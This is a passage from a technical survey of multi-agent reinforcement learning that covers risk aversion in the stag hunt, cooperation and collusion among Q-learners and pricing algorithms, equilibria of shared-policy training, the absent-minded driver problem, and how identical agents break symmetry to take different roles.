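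Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trained pairs of agents with different levels of risk aversion on a stag hunt played on a 9 × 9 grid. Each agent picks up a stag or a hare and then meets the other agent. If both bring stags, each receives 4. An agent with a hare always receives 2, and an agent with a stag receives nothing if the other brings a hare. The least risk-averse pairs learned to bring stags and earned a combined return of nearly 60 per episode, while the most risk-averse pairs settled on hares and earned about 20. Caution still has an advantage if the partner may fail later, because the reward for a hare doesn't depend on what the partner brings.

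The researchers call hare the risk-dominant outcome, but stag and hare tie under the usual definition, since *a* − *b* and *d* − *c* are both 2. In the population model of Mohammadi and colleagues, any risk aversion would break such a tie in favor of hare. The map also favored hare, because the hares were near the agents' starting positions and the stags were in the corners.

Gonzales and colleagues then made the partner unreliable by sometimes replacing its action with a fixed one. The hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' return dropped sharply. These results overstate the advantage of hunting hare because they are fractions of what each agent earned with a reliable partner. A pair that keeps all of a return of 20 earns less than one that keeps half of 60. The study also used only one training seed.

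Risk aversion reduced reward less in Overcooked, where moderately risk-averse agents earned about as much as the others with their usual partners. When the partner malfunctioned 30% of the time, the moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their reward, while risk-neutral and only slightly risk-averse agents kept less than 40%.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that risk-averse players in collaborative games can reach better outcomes than at a Nash equilibrium and free-ride less. This makes sense where one agent can do another's share of the work, because an agent that fears its partner will slack off has a reason to do more itself. In a stag hunt, an agent can't make up for a missing partner, so the cautious choice is to hunt hare.

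## Repeated dilemmas: cooperation under individual rewards and a shared policy

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained on their own rewards learn to defect because nothing an agent does can affect its partner's choice. If the same agents meet again and remember the last round, each can base its next move on what the other just did. Defecting still earns more in the current round, but it may reduce later rewards by more than that gain. A policy trained only on individual rewards can then learn to cooperate.

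### How much the future must count

The harshest form of retaliation is permanent. Under a rule called grim trigger, an agent cooperates until either player defects, and then defects forever. Suppose both players follow this rule in the game where mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1 and a lone defector gets 5. With discount factor γ, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ). An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good if

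3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, that is, γ ≥ 1/2.

If γ is the probability of another round, the game must last at least two rounds on average to sustain constant cooperation. No other punishment can sustain it at a lower γ, because a player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting.

Two milder rules are common in this literature. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise, so an agent using it repeats its action after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1. The table shows what each rule requires when both players use it and start by cooperating.

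| Rule | After one accidental defection | Lowest γ if a lone defector gets 5 | Lowest γ if a lone defector gets 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Both defect forever | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Both defect once, then cooperate | None below 1 | 1/2 |

Win-stay lose-shift recovers best from mistakes, but it returns to cooperation too quickly to deter defection when defecting against a cooperator yields 5. The defector receives 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of mutual cooperation, but gets most of it in the first round.

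Always defecting remains an equilibrium at every discount factor. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point out that the infinitely repeated game has both this equilibrium and mutual tit-for-tat, so learning has to select between them. The choice between grim trigger and constant defection is a stag hunt. With γ = 0.9, two grim-trigger players get 30 each and two defectors get 10 each. If a defector plays a grim-trigger player, the defector gets 14 and the grim-trigger player gets 9. Copies that pick grim trigger with probability *p* at the start of each game learn to cooperate if *p* is initially above 1/17. At γ = 0.6 the initial *p* must be above 1/2, and at γ = 1/2 no initial value below 1 is enough.

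An untrained network acts more or less at random regardless of what happened before, so it doesn't start with a choice between these two plans. Because the best reply to a partner that doesn't react is to defect, learning must escape mutual defection.

### Q-learners that play their own copies

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners can move from mutual defection to cooperation. In their setting, two copies of one Q-table play each other. The state is the last pair of actions, which each copy sees from its own perspective.

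Only three policies are consistent with the values they generate in self-play: always defecting, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. Tit-for-tat is not, because a tit-for-tat partner's next move depends only on what the agent did in the last round. If the agent cooperated, the partner will cooperate next, whether the partner itself cooperated or defected. The agent's best reply is therefore the same in either case, but under tit-for-tat it would cooperate if the partner had cooperated and defect if the partner had defected.

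The proof follows the table from constant defection to win-stay lose-shift. Suppose a lone defector gets 4 and γ = 0.8, so that defecting together forever is worth 5 and cooperating together forever is worth 15. The table initially favors defection in every state, but it values cooperation at 7 after mutual defection and at 12 after mutual cooperation. Without exploration, learning proceeds as follows:

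1. Both copies keep defecting, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls toward 5. Once it drops below 7, they try cooperation.
2. The table still favors defection after mutual cooperation, so the copies alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls toward 9.4. Once it drops below 12, they go on cooperating.
3. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation rises toward 15, and the policy no longer changes.

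The initial values have to be optimistic by the right amount. In this example, the first must lie between 5 and 9.4 and the second between 9.4 and 15. The copies must also start from mutual defection.

In this version of the proof, the copies always act alike because they read the same table and never explore. No copy ever defects alone, so the payoff for doing so does not affect what they learn. The shared random seed in Kant-Q had the same effect.

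Exploration breaks this symmetry, so the temptation to defect then matters. Bertrand and colleagues showed that with a small enough step size and exploration rate, the copies still reach win-stay lose-shift or the alternating policy of step 2 with high probability. The result requires the discount factor γ to exceed the gain from defecting alone divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, this ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so the theorem does not cover the standard example for any γ below 1.

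Their experiments used a much weaker temptation to defect. The reward for defecting alone was only 0.2 higher than for mutual cooperation, which was 1.6 higher than for mutual defection, and γ was 0.6 where the theorem requires only 0.125. They ran each combination of step size and exploration rate 100 times. Cooperation was likely when both were small, but no run led to cooperation when each copy took its less preferred action 20% of the time. Exploration makes retaliation less reliable, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. With these rewards, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 0.76 more than defecting if nobody explores, but only 0.12 more at an exploration rate of 20%.

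A deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, behaved similarly. After training against a random partner, it always defected. It then played against itself while exploration fell from 50% to 1%, and reached the win-stay lose-shift strategy after about 6,000 iterations.

### Collusion between pricing algorithms

When the players are firms, cooperation means keeping prices high at their customers' expense. In the best-known example, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two simulated firms repeatedly chose among 15 prices. Each firm had its own Q-table, received its own profit as reward, and saw both prices from the previous period. Across the learning settings tested, average profit ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

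Calvano and colleagues then forced one firm to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the deviating firm's discounted profits in more than 95% of cases. Firms without memory, or with little concern for future profits, priced close to the competitive level, as the theory of retaliation predicts. Grim trigger never appeared, probably because exploration would soon have set it off. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that grim trigger has the same weakness in pricing, while win-stay lose-shift can return to high prices after a deviation.

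These learners needed hundreds of thousands of periods. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reduced this to about 50,000 with a newer method based on neural networks, but the learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable in only 36% of simulations.

In a recent audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute that retaliation keeps the prices high. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and confirmed that a one-period price cut is usually unprofitable. But the best long-run plan against each trained partner raised profits by 17.5% on average. Both firms were playing best responses in only one pair, whereas Calvano's group had reported this for about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the earlier test as considering only one-step changes. They also trained their pairs for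 a fixed number of steps instead of waiting for behavior to stabilize, but the best plan still raised profits by 10.4% in five pairs trained to the original stopping rule.

Raising a price provoked much the same price war as cutting one. When the trained firms faced a grim-trigger opponent that started out cooperative, 77% undercut it within four periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices survive because, once exploration has faded, neither firm tries the deviations that would be profitable.

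Learners can cooperate even without memory of past moves, as Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) show in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. Suppose two Q-learners that rarely explore are both cooperating. One discovers that defection earns more reward and switches to it, and the other soon follows. Their estimates of the value of defecting then fall. Because they seldom try cooperation, their estimates of its value remain high from when both cooperated, and both return to it. The cycle depends on these outdated estimates and disappears if the algorithm updates the values of all actions at the same rate. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), it also disappears once exploration passes a threshold, which is higher when cooperation brings higher rewards.

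### Nine hundred agents with one network

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid whose opposite edges join. At each step, every agent chooses one action and plays it against its four neighbors, and its reward is the average of the four payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one agent defects, the defector gets 1 + *D* and the cooperator gets −*D*, where *D* is the strength of the dilemma.

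All agents use and train one deep Q-network. Its input is five binary numbers, the last actions of the agent and its four neighbors. Agents choose actions at random, with a higher probability for the action with the higher estimated value, and a temperature sets how random the choice is. The temperature falls steadily over 95,000 training steps, and exploration strength *B* is the average temperature over the first half of those steps. Training then stops, and cooperation is measured for 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.10. The experiment uses 30 random seeds.

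Cooperation fell as either *B* or *D* increased, with *D* ranging from 0.10 to 0.40. The largest *D* at which at least 55% of actions were cooperative declined steadily as exploration increased. At *D* = 0.25, cooperation stayed relatively high up to about *B* = 0.2 and then dropped. Populations of 1,600 and 2,500 agents showed the same pattern.

Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the network's internal representations. At low exploration, the hidden-layer activity that accompanied cooperation and defection occupied partly separate regions. At high exploration, these regions became less distinct, and cooperative choices became rare. The average gap between the two actions' estimated values shrank toward zero, while the values stayed bounded. Training was therefore stable but ended in a policy with little cooperation. In their account, the shared network receives conflicting signals from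 agents in different situations and can't represent them all.

They tested this by changing the system in several ways:

- **Ten groups.** They divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. The largest *D* that sustained cooperation fell at first but partly recovered at high exploration. The groups cooperated so much less overall, however, that the researchers had to lower the criterion from 55% to 15%.
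- **Signals about training.** Adding the current temperature to the input helped a little at low and moderate exploration and hurt at high exploration. A signal of training progress helped only in a narrow middle range. With both signals, cooperation remained stable and even rose slightly as exploration increased.
- **Different neighbors.** A random network and a modular one, with four neighbors per agent, gave almost the same results as the grid. Cooperation was low at every exploration level in a small-world network, where some links connect distant agents. The paper's abstract says that random networks eliminate cooperation, but these results contradict it.

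### Representations or incentives

A simpler explanation is that each agent is trained on its own reward, which favors defection unless the neighbors retaliate. In this game, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by *D* whatever its neighbors do, and each cooperating neighbor raises it by (1 + *D*)/4. Cooperating once therefore makes up for this loss only if it leads neighbors to cooperate about 4*D*/(1 + *D*) more times later. This threshold is 0.36 at *D* = 0.10, 0.8 at *D* = 0.25 and 1.14 at *D* = 0.40.

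Exploration weakens such responses. Suppose a neighbor values its preferred action 0.2 above the other, and a single defection reverses its preference. The defection lowers its chance of cooperating by 76 percentage points at a temperature of 0.1, but by only 20 points at a temperature of 0.5. If all four neighbors react this way, cooperating rather than defecting yields about 3 more cooperative acts in the next round at the low temperature and 0.8 more at the high one. At *D* = 0.25, 0.8 is just enough to break even.

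Weng and Lee reject incentives as the explanation because cooperation collapses even when the payoffs stay fixed. But in a repeated game, an agent's incentives also depend on how the other agents respond, and exploration changes those responses. Bertrand's group also saw cooperation lost at high exploration, using Q-tables instead of neural networks.

Several of their own results also count against limited representational capacity as the explanation for the collapse. Five binary inputs have only 32 combinations, so a network with 96 hidden units should be able to represent a separate value for each. Larger hidden layers did not prevent the collapse. If agents sharing one network interfered with one another, ten networks should have produced more cooperation, but they produced much less. The blurred representations may simply result from the policy no longer cooperating, since training does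 little to separate situations in which a network acts the same way.

Incentives don't explain everything, though. If neighbors didn't react, defecting at *D* = 0.25 should be worth 0.25 more than cooperating, and agents would cooperate about 8% of the time at the evaluation temperature. But the measured difference approached zero, which would bring cooperation close to 50%. Either the neighbors' reactions nearly offset the advantage of defecting, or the network failed to learn the difference. The benefit of adding both training signals suggests that changing conditions during learning also affect the results. However, the temperature falls linearly with training time, so the second signal adds almost no information to the first, and missing information alone can't explain why only the combination worked throughout.

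Two further experiments could separate the explanations. One would replace the network with a shared table of 32 states, which has no hidden representation to degrade. The other would keep the network and the exploration but reward each agent with the average payoff of its neighborhood or the whole population. If cooperation returned with averaged rewards, the individual rewards would be the main cause. Present evidence suggests they are a more likely cause than a failure of representation, though such a failure may still make the problem worse.

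### Cooperation without a universalizing objective

Agents with individual rewards can sustain cooperation if they observe past moves, value the future enough and respond reliably to defection. They must also learn to reach the cooperative equilibrium. In the proof by Bertrand's group, this depended on optimistic initial values and little exploration. Sharing a policy helps agents reach the equilibrium because all copies change together, but in the pricing experiments, separate learners also kept each other's payoffs high.

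Cooperation is less secure when it lasts only because no agent tries the profitable deviation, since it can end as soon as an agent explores again or a new one arrives. The shared-policy objective does not need retaliation to support cooperation during training, and in the standard prisoner's dilemma it favors cooperation even when γ = 0. This does not establish whether cooperation would last if one agent pursued only its own reward.

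## When the best common policy is stable against deviation

Training can produce a good common policy that any single agent would do better to abandon. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the best common policy is to cooperate, yet a lone defector gets 5 instead of 3. Common-payoff games don't have this problem. Economists have known since the 1970s that the best combination of strategies in such a game is a Nash equilibrium, since a change that helped one player would help all of them. That result does not cover shared-policy training, which considers only combinations where the agents use the same policy and may stop at a local optimum. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that even these local optima are Nash equilibria in common-payoff games.

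### Symmetries, orbits and local optima

A symmetry of a game here is a renumbering of the players that leaves the game unchanged. In a fully symmetric game such as the prisoner's dilemma, every renumbering is a symmetry. A player's orbit is the set of players whose places it can take under a chosen set of symmetries. Players in the same orbit must use the same strategy.

In one example, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, and each offers either food or drink. The guests at each corner can reach their own robot and the two neighboring ones. The team earns 2 for each group of guests that can get both food and drink, 1 for each that can get only drink, and 0 for each that can't get drink. If the designer respects quarter turns of the square, all four robots are in one orbit and must share a policy. Their best common policy is to offer drink with probability 2 − √2, about 59%,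 which yields an average of 1.66 per group. If the designer respects only half turns, just the opposite robots have to match, so one pair can offer food and the other drink, and the team earns 2 for every group.

A combination of strategies is a local symmetric optimum if it respects the chosen symmetries and no small change that also respects them can improve it. The main theorem is that in a common-payoff game, every local symmetric optimum is a Nash equilibrium.

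The proof assumes the opposite, that one of *n* players in an orbit could switch to action *a* and raise the payoff by *g*. Now let each of the *n* players switch to *a* with a small probability *p* and otherwise act as before. Usually nobody switches, and when somebody does, it is nearly always only one player. With ten players and *p* = 0.001, one player switches about 220 times as often as several do. The payoff therefore rises by roughly *npg*, and if *p* is small enough, this outweighs any harm from several players switching at once. Since this small change is symmetric and raises the payoff, the players were not at a local optimum.

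A local condition can rule out distant deviations because a player's expected payoff is linear in its own action probabilities. If a distant strategy gives a higher payoff, so does a small step toward it.

The theorem limits what engineers can do when shared training stops improving. Emmons and colleagues point out that at a symmetric local optimum, any further improvement requires changing at least two agents, so the natural next step of releasing one agent from the shared network and training it further can't help.

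### Two taxis and ten robots

Two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile, can each drive a group home or to work. Emmons and colleagues give three versions of the payoffs.

| Destinations | Different permits | Identical taxis | Large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both home | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Auto home, Mobile work | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Auto work, Mobile home | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both work | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With different permits, the game is not symmetric. Separate gradient updates send Auto to work and Mobile home, which is the best outcome.

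Identical taxis face the same problem as the two workers who must choose different tasks, so the best common policy is again a fair coin toss, which earns 1.5. The taxis would earn 2 if they split up, but neither can raise the payoff alone, because every strategy earns 1.5 against a partner that tosses a coin.

Large groups need both taxis, so a shared policy that goes to work with probability *p* has an expected payoff of 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). Tossing a fair coin (*p* = 1/2) is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is now the worst common policy instead of the best. The converse of the theorem is therefore false, because a common policy can be a Nash equilibrium without being the best one.

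In the other example, ten robots choose among actions *a*, *b* and *c*. They earn 1 if all play *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one plays *b* and the rest play *c*, and 0 otherwise. Robots that share a policy have the best chance of reaching the second outcome if each plays *b* a tenth of the time and *c* otherwise, but this succeeds in only 39% of attempts. Playing *a* is the better common policy unless the second outcome earns more than about 2.6.

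Local search may still miss the best common policy. If the robots start by choosing all three actions equally often, playing *c* more raises the expected payoff most, because *c* is the action that nine robots need. Gradient ascent then ends at the mixture of *b* and *c*, with an expected payoff of about 0.39. This mixture is also a local symmetric optimum, so no robot can raise the expected payoff by deviating alone.

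### When several agents deviate together

Two taxis that each toss a coin can earn more if they shift their probabilities in opposite directions. If Auto goes to work 60% of the time and Mobile 40%, they earn 1.52 instead of 1.5. The ten robots that all play *a* can't improve this way, because any small joint change makes them fail more often.

Emmons and colleagues prove that in a non-degenerate common-payoff game, a local symmetric optimum is also a local optimum among all combinations of strategies, symmetric or not, if and only if it is deterministic. If players randomize at an equilibrium, each is indifferent among the actions it uses. But once some of them shift toward particular actions, another player usually starts to prefer some of its own actions, and they can raise the shared payoff by deviating together. At a deterministic optimum, a small deviation by one player reduces the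 reward in proportion to its size, while any benefit from two players deviating together is proportional to the product of their deviations, which is much smaller.

Non-degeneracy excludes games where these arguments fail because of ties. A deterministic equilibrium is degenerate if two or more players could each switch to another action on their own without lowering the payoff. A randomized one is degenerate if the players' choices among the actions they use don't affect the payoff. Suppose two players earn 1 whenever either plays *a*, 1.1 if one plays *b* and the other *c*, and −10 if both play *b* or both play *c*. The best common policy is to play *a*, but neither player lowers the payoff by switching from *a* while the other still plays it. If one player shifts 10% of its probability to *b* and the other shifts 10% to *c*, their expected payoff rises to 1.001.

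To see how often good common policies are unstable, the researchers generated 100 symmetric common-payoff games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. They searched each game 20 times from random starting points, ten with a standard optimizer and ten with replicator dynamics, in which actions that earn more than average become more frequent. The best policy they found was randomized, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of games with random payoffs, depending on the size of the game. In coordination games, which reward only matching actions, it was never randomized.

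A single search found this best policy between 24% and 93% of the time, and a set of ten searches found it at least 87% of the time. The true success rates may be lower, because the researchers didn't know the optimum and could compare each search only with the best of the 20 searches. Coordination games had stable solutions, but with five players and five actions, a single search succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

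When the best common policy is unstable, tiny differences in payoff can lead to large losses. The researchers gave players in the unstable random games tiny payoff differences, chosen to do the most damage, then let all players switch to their best responses at once. The original common payoff fell by 56% to 90% on average, depending on the size of the game. Similarly, if each of the identical taxis gets a tiny bonus for driving to work, both go there, and the payoff drops from 1.5 to 1. These losses are a worst case, since real agents might adjust slowly or take turns.

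### When the payoffs are not shared

The theorem holds approximately if the players' payoffs are nearly equal. If each player's payoff differs from a common one by at most ε, a player can gain at most 2ε by deviating from the local symmetric optimum of the common-payoff game.

This guarantee is too weak to help in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players receive the average of their payoffs, each gets 2.5 when one defects alone. Cooperation is then an equilibrium, because defecting lowers a player's payoff from 3 to 2.5. The original payoffs differ from the averages by up to 2.5, so the bound allows a lone defector to gain as much as 5. The actual gain under the original payoffs is 2. Copies trained on the average reward have no reason to defect as long as they keep that objective, but an owner who retrains one copy on its own reward can gain from its defection.

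### The absent-minded driver

One agent acting at two moments can face the same problem as two copies. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who must leave the highway at the second exit to get home. The exits look alike, and the driver can't remember having passed one. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and passing both pays 1. The driver has to use one rule for both exits. Continuing with probability *p* earns

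4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, with a value of 4/3. Always continuing earns only 1.

The driver may want to change this plan on reaching an exit. Under the plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so the exit the driver is at is the first with probability 3/5. A driver who could now reset *p* for this exit and any later one would choose 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox because the driver has learned nothing unexpected and has the same preferences as before.

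The conflict disappears if the driver can change only the present action. Leaving now earns 4 with probability 2/5, or 1.6 on average. Continuing earns 2 on average if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, which also averages 1.6. Neither action is better, so the driver has no reason to deviate from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that this holds for every optimal plan: changing only the present action never raises the expected payoff. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) shows the same for agents without memory in a broad class of environments. It also shows that a policy can meet this condition without being optimal.

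Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, concluded that there is no paradox, since a driver at one exit controls only what happens there. Piccione and Rubinstein, in their reply *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), were not persuaded that this is the only reasonable view. They note that a driver who expects a change of plan to carry over to later exits has a different consistent rule, leaving with probability 5/9. By the formula above, that rule earns about 1.19, less than the original plan. In software, the distinction is between modifying one running copy and modifying the shared network. The value of changing the network is what the whole new plan earns from the start.

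Itzhak Gilboa recast the driver as two agents, each equally likely to face the first exit. Their only symmetric equilibrium is the driver's optimal plan, in which each leaves with probability 1/3. But if one agent always leaves and the other always continues, their average payoff is 2. Like the identical taxis, they do best by acting differently, which a single driver can't do.

### Copies that face an opponent

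Emmons and colleagues extend their theorem to several competing teams. If no team can gain by a small change to its common policy, then no member of any team can gain by deviating alone. However, there may be no set of common policies that meets this condition.

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, add a policeman to the driver's problem. The policeman waits either at the first exit or farther along the highway, and a camera guards the second exit. If the driver continues with probability *p* and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability *q*, the driver escapes with probability *p*²*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Randomizing is always worse for the driver than the better of two fixed plans, always exiting or always continuing. The game has no equilibrium because the policeman can defeat either plan by anticipating it.

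Equilibria do exist if the driver can change only one action at a time, and Lambert and colleagues prove this for every finite game. Such an equilibrium can be poor for the driver. In one, the driver continues 62% of the time, the policeman waits at the exit 45% of the time, and the driver escapes with probability 0.38. Always leaving at the first exit would raise this to 0.55. *DelAC* (Lee and Hung, 2026) uses equilibria of the same kind for teams of identical agents, training one policy network per team. It proves that an equilibrium exists in which no member can gain by deviating alone, but the whole team might still gain by changing its common policy.

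### How hard these equilibria are to find

In two-player symmetric games with a common payoff, the symmetric Nash equilibria are exactly the points where gradient ascent on that payoff stops, as Ghosh and Hollender (2024) explain in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*. Some of these equilibria are bad, such as when taxis that ought to travel together each toss a coin. Gradient methods find approximate equilibria quickly, but Ghosh and Hollender proved that finding very precise ones is as hard as any problem in the class CLS, for which researchers know no fast general method.

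Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, extended the analysis to more players and to symmetries that relabel actions. In their example, two players each pick a color and score only if they match, earning 10 for red or 12 for any of three other colors. If nothing distinguishes those three, the players must choose among them at random, which earns 4 on average, so red is better. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is about the best general method for finding equilibria that respect given symmetries in team games. The problem is even harder when teams compete. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved that with two opposing teams of three, finding a symmetric equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium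 in general games.

Those are worst-case results, so some methods may be faster in practice. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms on 61 problems in which a single decision-maker forgets earlier information. Regret matching, which favors actions that would have done better so far, was often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent and reached values at least as high.

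### Policies that a network can represent

The proof by Emmons and colleagues requires that agents can move a little probability onto any single action. Many policies for continuous actions don't allow this. A robot arm, for example, may draw its movements from a Gaussian (a bell curve) whose center is the only thing training adjusts. Suppose the reward is modest for movements near 0, large for movements near 10, and zero in between. A narrow curve centered at 0 is a local optimum because shifting it slightly lowers the reward, yet one arm could raise the team's reward by moving its curve to 10.

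Tasks with several steps raise a similar difficulty, because the theorem treats a complete plan as one action, while a network usually randomizes separately at each step. Suppose turning left earns 1, turning right and then pressing a button earns 2, and turning right without pressing earns 0. An agent that turns left, and would not press the button if it turned right, is at a local optimum of its step-by-step probabilities. Turning right slightly more often loses reward, and a higher probability of pressing the button has no effect if the agent never turns right. Shifting a little probability to the complete plan of turning right and pressing would raise the reward immediately, but small changes to the separate steps can't produce that shift. Here, retraining one agent may improve the team's result even after shared training has reached a local optimum.

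## How agents with one policy take different roles

The two identical taxis earn 1.5 on average if each tosses a coin to choose its destination, but they would earn 2 if one drove home and the other drove to work. Either trip is easy to make, but it is hard for two copies of one policy to settle which copy makes which trip.

Copies of a deterministic policy that begin with the same observation all take the same action. If the environment treats them alike, they all receive the same next observation and never diverge. A longer memory doesn't help, because the copies' memories are identical too. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trace this result to Dana Angluin, who proved in 1980 that anonymous processors in a network cannot break symmetry deterministically, meaning that if they start out identical, they cannot come to act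 differently. Robots often avoid the problem because they stand in different places and see different things. When they see the same thing, the difference has to come from random numbers or from the designer.

### What independent randomization achieves

In the XOR game, two workers must choose different tasks. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a shared policy without labels cannot learn to play this game optimally, because its copies choose different tasks at most half the time.

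Two separate policies can learn different roles when the agents are rewarded for picking different tasks. If they pick task A with probabilities *p* and *q*, the gradient of the expected reward is 1 − 2*q* for *p* and 1 − 2*p* for *q*. Both gradients are zero when *p* and *q* are 1/2, but any difference between the two probabilities grows. If *p* is 0.51 and *q* is 1/2, *q* starts to fall, and once it is below 1/2, *p* rises further. Chance differences at the start of training therefore break the symmetry, and each agent keeps the role it settles into.

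Fu and colleagues also proved that value decomposition, a popular family of methods, cannot represent this game even with separate networks. These methods give each agent its own action values, and the agents must be able to find every best joint action by each choosing its highest-valued action. If worker 1 values A above B, the outcome in which worker 1 does B must rank lower, although it is equally good. If both workers value A and B equally, all four outcomes rank the same.

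With *n* agents and *n* tasks, the best common policy for covering every task picks each task with probability 1/*n* and succeeds with probability *n*!/*n*ⁿ.

| Agents and tasks | Chance that all tasks are covered | Average share of tasks covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 22% | 70% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 65% |

How much this matters depends on the reward. With ten agents, a team rewarded only if it covers every task will almost certainly fail, while a team rewarded for each task it covers still gets about two thirds of the maximum.

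Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the loss grows exponentially. An even number *n* of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and otherwise it earns nothing. A shared policy that chooses 0 with probability θ earns

2θ^(*n*/2)(1 − θ)^(*n*/2),

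which is highest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. Ten agents then earn 0.2% of the optimum. The example is harsh because the reward specifies which agents belong together. If any even split counted, ten agents tossing coins would succeed 25% of the time. Most of the loss comes from agents not knowing which half they are in, which a label would tell them.

Random numbers break symmetry only if each agent draws its own. The shared seed in Kant-Q preserves symmetry, since copies that use the same random number make the same choice.

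### A dilemma in which taking turns pays best

Sometimes the best common policy in a prisoner's dilemma also calls for different actions. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 7 while its partner gets 0. If both copies cooperate with probability *p*, each expects

*V*(*p*, *p*) = 3*p*² + 7*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 5*p* − 3*p*².

Each copy's expected payoff peaks at about 3.08, when *p* = 5/6. Both copies then cooperate 69% of the time, exactly one defects 28% of the time, and both defect 3% of the time.

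If the copies took turns defecting, each would average 3.5. Randomizing independently achieves less than a fifth of the possible gain over constant cooperation, because defecting more often to get the 7 also makes mutual defection more common. To take turns, the copies must decide which one defects first.

### Labels

The simplest way to let agents with one policy take different roles is to add each agent's index to its observation. Terry and colleagues proved that a single network can then represent any set of individual policies. In the dilemma, agent 1 could defect in odd rounds and agent 2 in even ones.

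Fu and colleagues measured the benefit of labels in a game called Bridge, where two agents at opposite ends of a single-file bridge have to swap places, so one must step aside. A shared policy without labels earned −0.64, while a shared policy with labels and a pair of separate policies each earned the optimal −0.48.

They also tested labels on ten StarCraft maps. On 5m_vs_6m, the shared network's median win rate was 89.1% with labels and 35.3% without. Without labels it did worse than separate networks, so sharing helped on this map only when labels identified the unit the network was controlling. On 6h_vs_8z, the shared network won 79.9% even without labels, far more than separate networks. On MMM2, labels made no clear difference.

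A network that can represent different roles may still fail to learn them. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared three designs in two repeated games with as many actions as agents. In one game, an agent that chooses an action alone gets 1, and *k* agents that choose the same action get 1/*k* each. In the other, each agent gets 1 if all agents choose the same action, and less when fewer others match its choice. Every agent sees what each agent did in the previous round. The table gives the average rewards over ten seeds. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, gives the average reward if all agents chose at random.

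| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared, no labels | Shared, labels | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Differ | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Match | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Match | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

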